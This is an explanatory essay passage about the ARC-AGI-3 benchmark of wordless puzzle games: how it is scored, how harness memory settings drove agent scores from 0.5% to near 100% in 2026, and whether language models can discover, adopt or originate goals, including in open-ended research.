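Most deployed agents learn more simply, by keeping a record. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the program that runs a language model as an agent a "harness". A harness can save what the agent finds out at one step and supply it at the next. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released a test that gives some idea of how much an agent can learn this way.

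### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small computer games that test whether an agent can explore an unfamiliar environment, work out how it behaves, identify a goal and plan how to reach it. The player isn't told the rules, sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

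The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they avoid conventions such as green for "go". Each has several levels, and an easy opening level takes the place of instructions. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers generally rejected a level if random play solved it more than once in 10,000 attempts, but they tolerated lucky wins on opening levels.

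The foundation keeps 110 of the games private because it thinks developers' models had learned too much about its earlier puzzles. The files for those puzzles represent colours as numbers, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that a version of Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. New, private games also reduce a related problem that Sutton complained about to Patel, which is that outsiders can't tell whether a language model has generalised because they have to guess what it has already seen.

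Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. For each level, the human baseline is the number of moves made by the middle performer among those who completed it. A model's score for a level is

S = (h / a)²,

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of moves that the model made. Somebody who takes twice as many moves as the baseline therefore scores 25%, and somebody who takes ten times as many scores 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small, capped bonus. The model can think for as long as it likes between moves, because only moves count.

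Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many moves as the baseline on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for that game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%. The final score is the average over all the games.

The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person would finish them all. OpenAI estimated from gameplay records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the 25 public games.

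### A simulator for guards and patrols

One public game, tu93, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra played it in an experimental set-up where it could write and run its own programs. It began with a program for finding its way through the maze, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. Another program compared these models' predictions with what happened in the game.

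This is imagination in the sense of simulation, because Astra worked out rules from its own observations, turned them into a simulator and planned with it. This also partly answers Sutton's complaint that a language model isn't surprised by what happens, since Astra could find the error and correct its program when a prediction failed, even though its weights didn't change. Javed said he knew of no system that plans with a model built on abstractions it discovered itself. Astra is at least a partial counterexample, because it had to discover how these particular patrols behaved, though it presumably knew about mazes and patrols from its training.

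Because Astra used programs, this tested Astra and its tools together, whereas the human testers had neither programs nor notepaper. In the standard set-up, Astra had no such tools and had to rely on notes, for which it developed a compressed notation a bit like algebra. In another game, for instance, one line recorded the order in which to extend one coloured mechanism, retract a second and shorten the first again. ARC Prize had seen other models keep notes, but found Astra's unusually precise.

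### From 0.5% to 100%

When the foundation released the test, the best score was 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two later models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly. In the table, the standard harness is the same for every company's model, while the adapter lets a model use the memory features its developer designed.

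| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |

The figure for Opus 5 comes from Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, and the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra come from an ARC Prize statement quoted by thezvi. By November several companies had reached this level. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These are probably adapter scores, since the same list shows 100% for GPT-6.2.

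OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the harness makes such a difference. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out much of the game again each turn. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest parts. After OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting the oldest parts, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

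OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize later ran Astra with both harnesses itself and also found a large difference. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the setting where it did the least reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points higher than Astra's best score on the standard harness. It also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, because the two models had different harnesses. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

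Using the adapter might be cheating. Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. An early experiment shows why he rejects these harnesses. With one that researchers had designed around a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Strands Agents reports 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness. If that result comes from the public games, it means little, since the foundation has released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

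Letting a system keep its own earlier reasoning is a much more general kind of help. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly at these games, and letting them remember it wouldn't be cheating. The adapter results are therefore strong evidence that a system with frozen weights can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game while playing it. They don't show that notes and summaries would be enough for a job that takes ten years to learn.

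### What the scores leave open

With the adapter, Astra took fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The best models tended either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected machines to need much more exploration than people, even in games they eventually solved. These results count against the common view that language models can't learn anything new without a huge amount of practice.

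However, counting moves measures only the practice a player gets inside the game. Astra and the human testers started with very different experience, which Chollet's definition of intelligence is supposed to account for. Some of the improvement could also come from training on similar games. The foundation believes this happened with its earlier puzzles, intentionally or not, and keeping games private doesn't stop developers from generating many imitations. The foundation tries to discount such preparation, but outsiders can't inspect everything a company used for training.

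Astra's adapter run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while a human tester cost about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game finished. Two months later, the cost had fallen to about $75 a game with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Success at the earlier puzzles doesn't guarantee success at the games. In ARC Prize's list, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% and 2.55%. These models seem to be better at finding a rule in examples chosen for them than at deciding which examples to collect. Exploration may therefore be a separate ability that developers have to add, and the leading laboratories appear to have added it within a few months.

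ARC Prize says Astra's result is not proof of general intelligence. The games are small, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Each level also has a definite end, whereas an agent outside a game may never find out whether it has succeeded.

### Finding a goal, accepting one and choosing one

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls goal-setting "a cornerstone of autonomy" and says that the agent must decide what to aim for using "its own intrinsic drive" and clues from the game. But the foundation tells each model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model still has to discover what counts as winning, but these instructions already give it a reason to find out. By September, ARC Prize was describing goal-setting more modestly, as identifying which future states to aim for when rewards are rare.

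Astra has shown that a language model can discover a goal hidden in its surroundings, but discovering a goal doesn't mean adopting it. A detective can work out that a burglar was looking for jewels without wanting them herself, and the discovery is useful to her only because she already wants to solve the case.

Language models can also adopt goals that people assign. A coding agent does this when it works on a user's request, as does an agent told to win a game. Models are less reliable when the request is vague. thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. The model had just found the hidden goal of every private game it played, but the games showed when a level was complete, whereas a user may not know what they want until they see the wrong result.

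Originating a goal means starting to pursue something that nobody assigned and that isn't just a step towards an assigned goal. The evidence that language models do this is harder to interpret. The models in *Absolute Zero* chose their own exercises, but to earn a reward that the researchers had defined. The agents that pursued unrequested aims in 2026 may have been following habits from training. The best of these examples is Astra, which investigated an oddly moving red ball in Yang and colleagues' simulated room even though nobody had told it that the ball mattered. This looks like curiosity, but it was one short investigation.

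People's goals have outside causes too. A woman may decide to study malaria because her brother had it, but she still weighs that goal against other things she could do with her life, and keeps to it when nobody is checking. No experiment has shown a language model weighing a goal in this way and keeping to it over months or years. Laboratories have little reason to try, since their customers want agents that work on the customers' problems.

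### Who chooses the research question

Scientific research is a good place to look for the difference, because choosing a problem is part of the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues took research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both resulting papers. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

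Two cases are too few to show how often agents would fail, and newer models might do better. The original researchers may also have favored papers that took an approach like their own. But people had given the agents the questions, so the agents didn't fail because they lacked a goal. They still had to decide which experiments would answer a question convincingly and when a result was worth reporting, and an automatic checker can't easily reward either decision.

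In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI added that "people still set our research priorities".

That division of work could reflect what the system can't do or what OpenAI doesn't want it to do. A company would have good reasons to keep control of its priorities even if its models were excellent at choosing them. To find out whether they are, researchers could give an agent and some human scientists the same budget and field, but no question. After a year, experts who didn't know which projects came from the agent could judge whether each project's questions had been worth asking.
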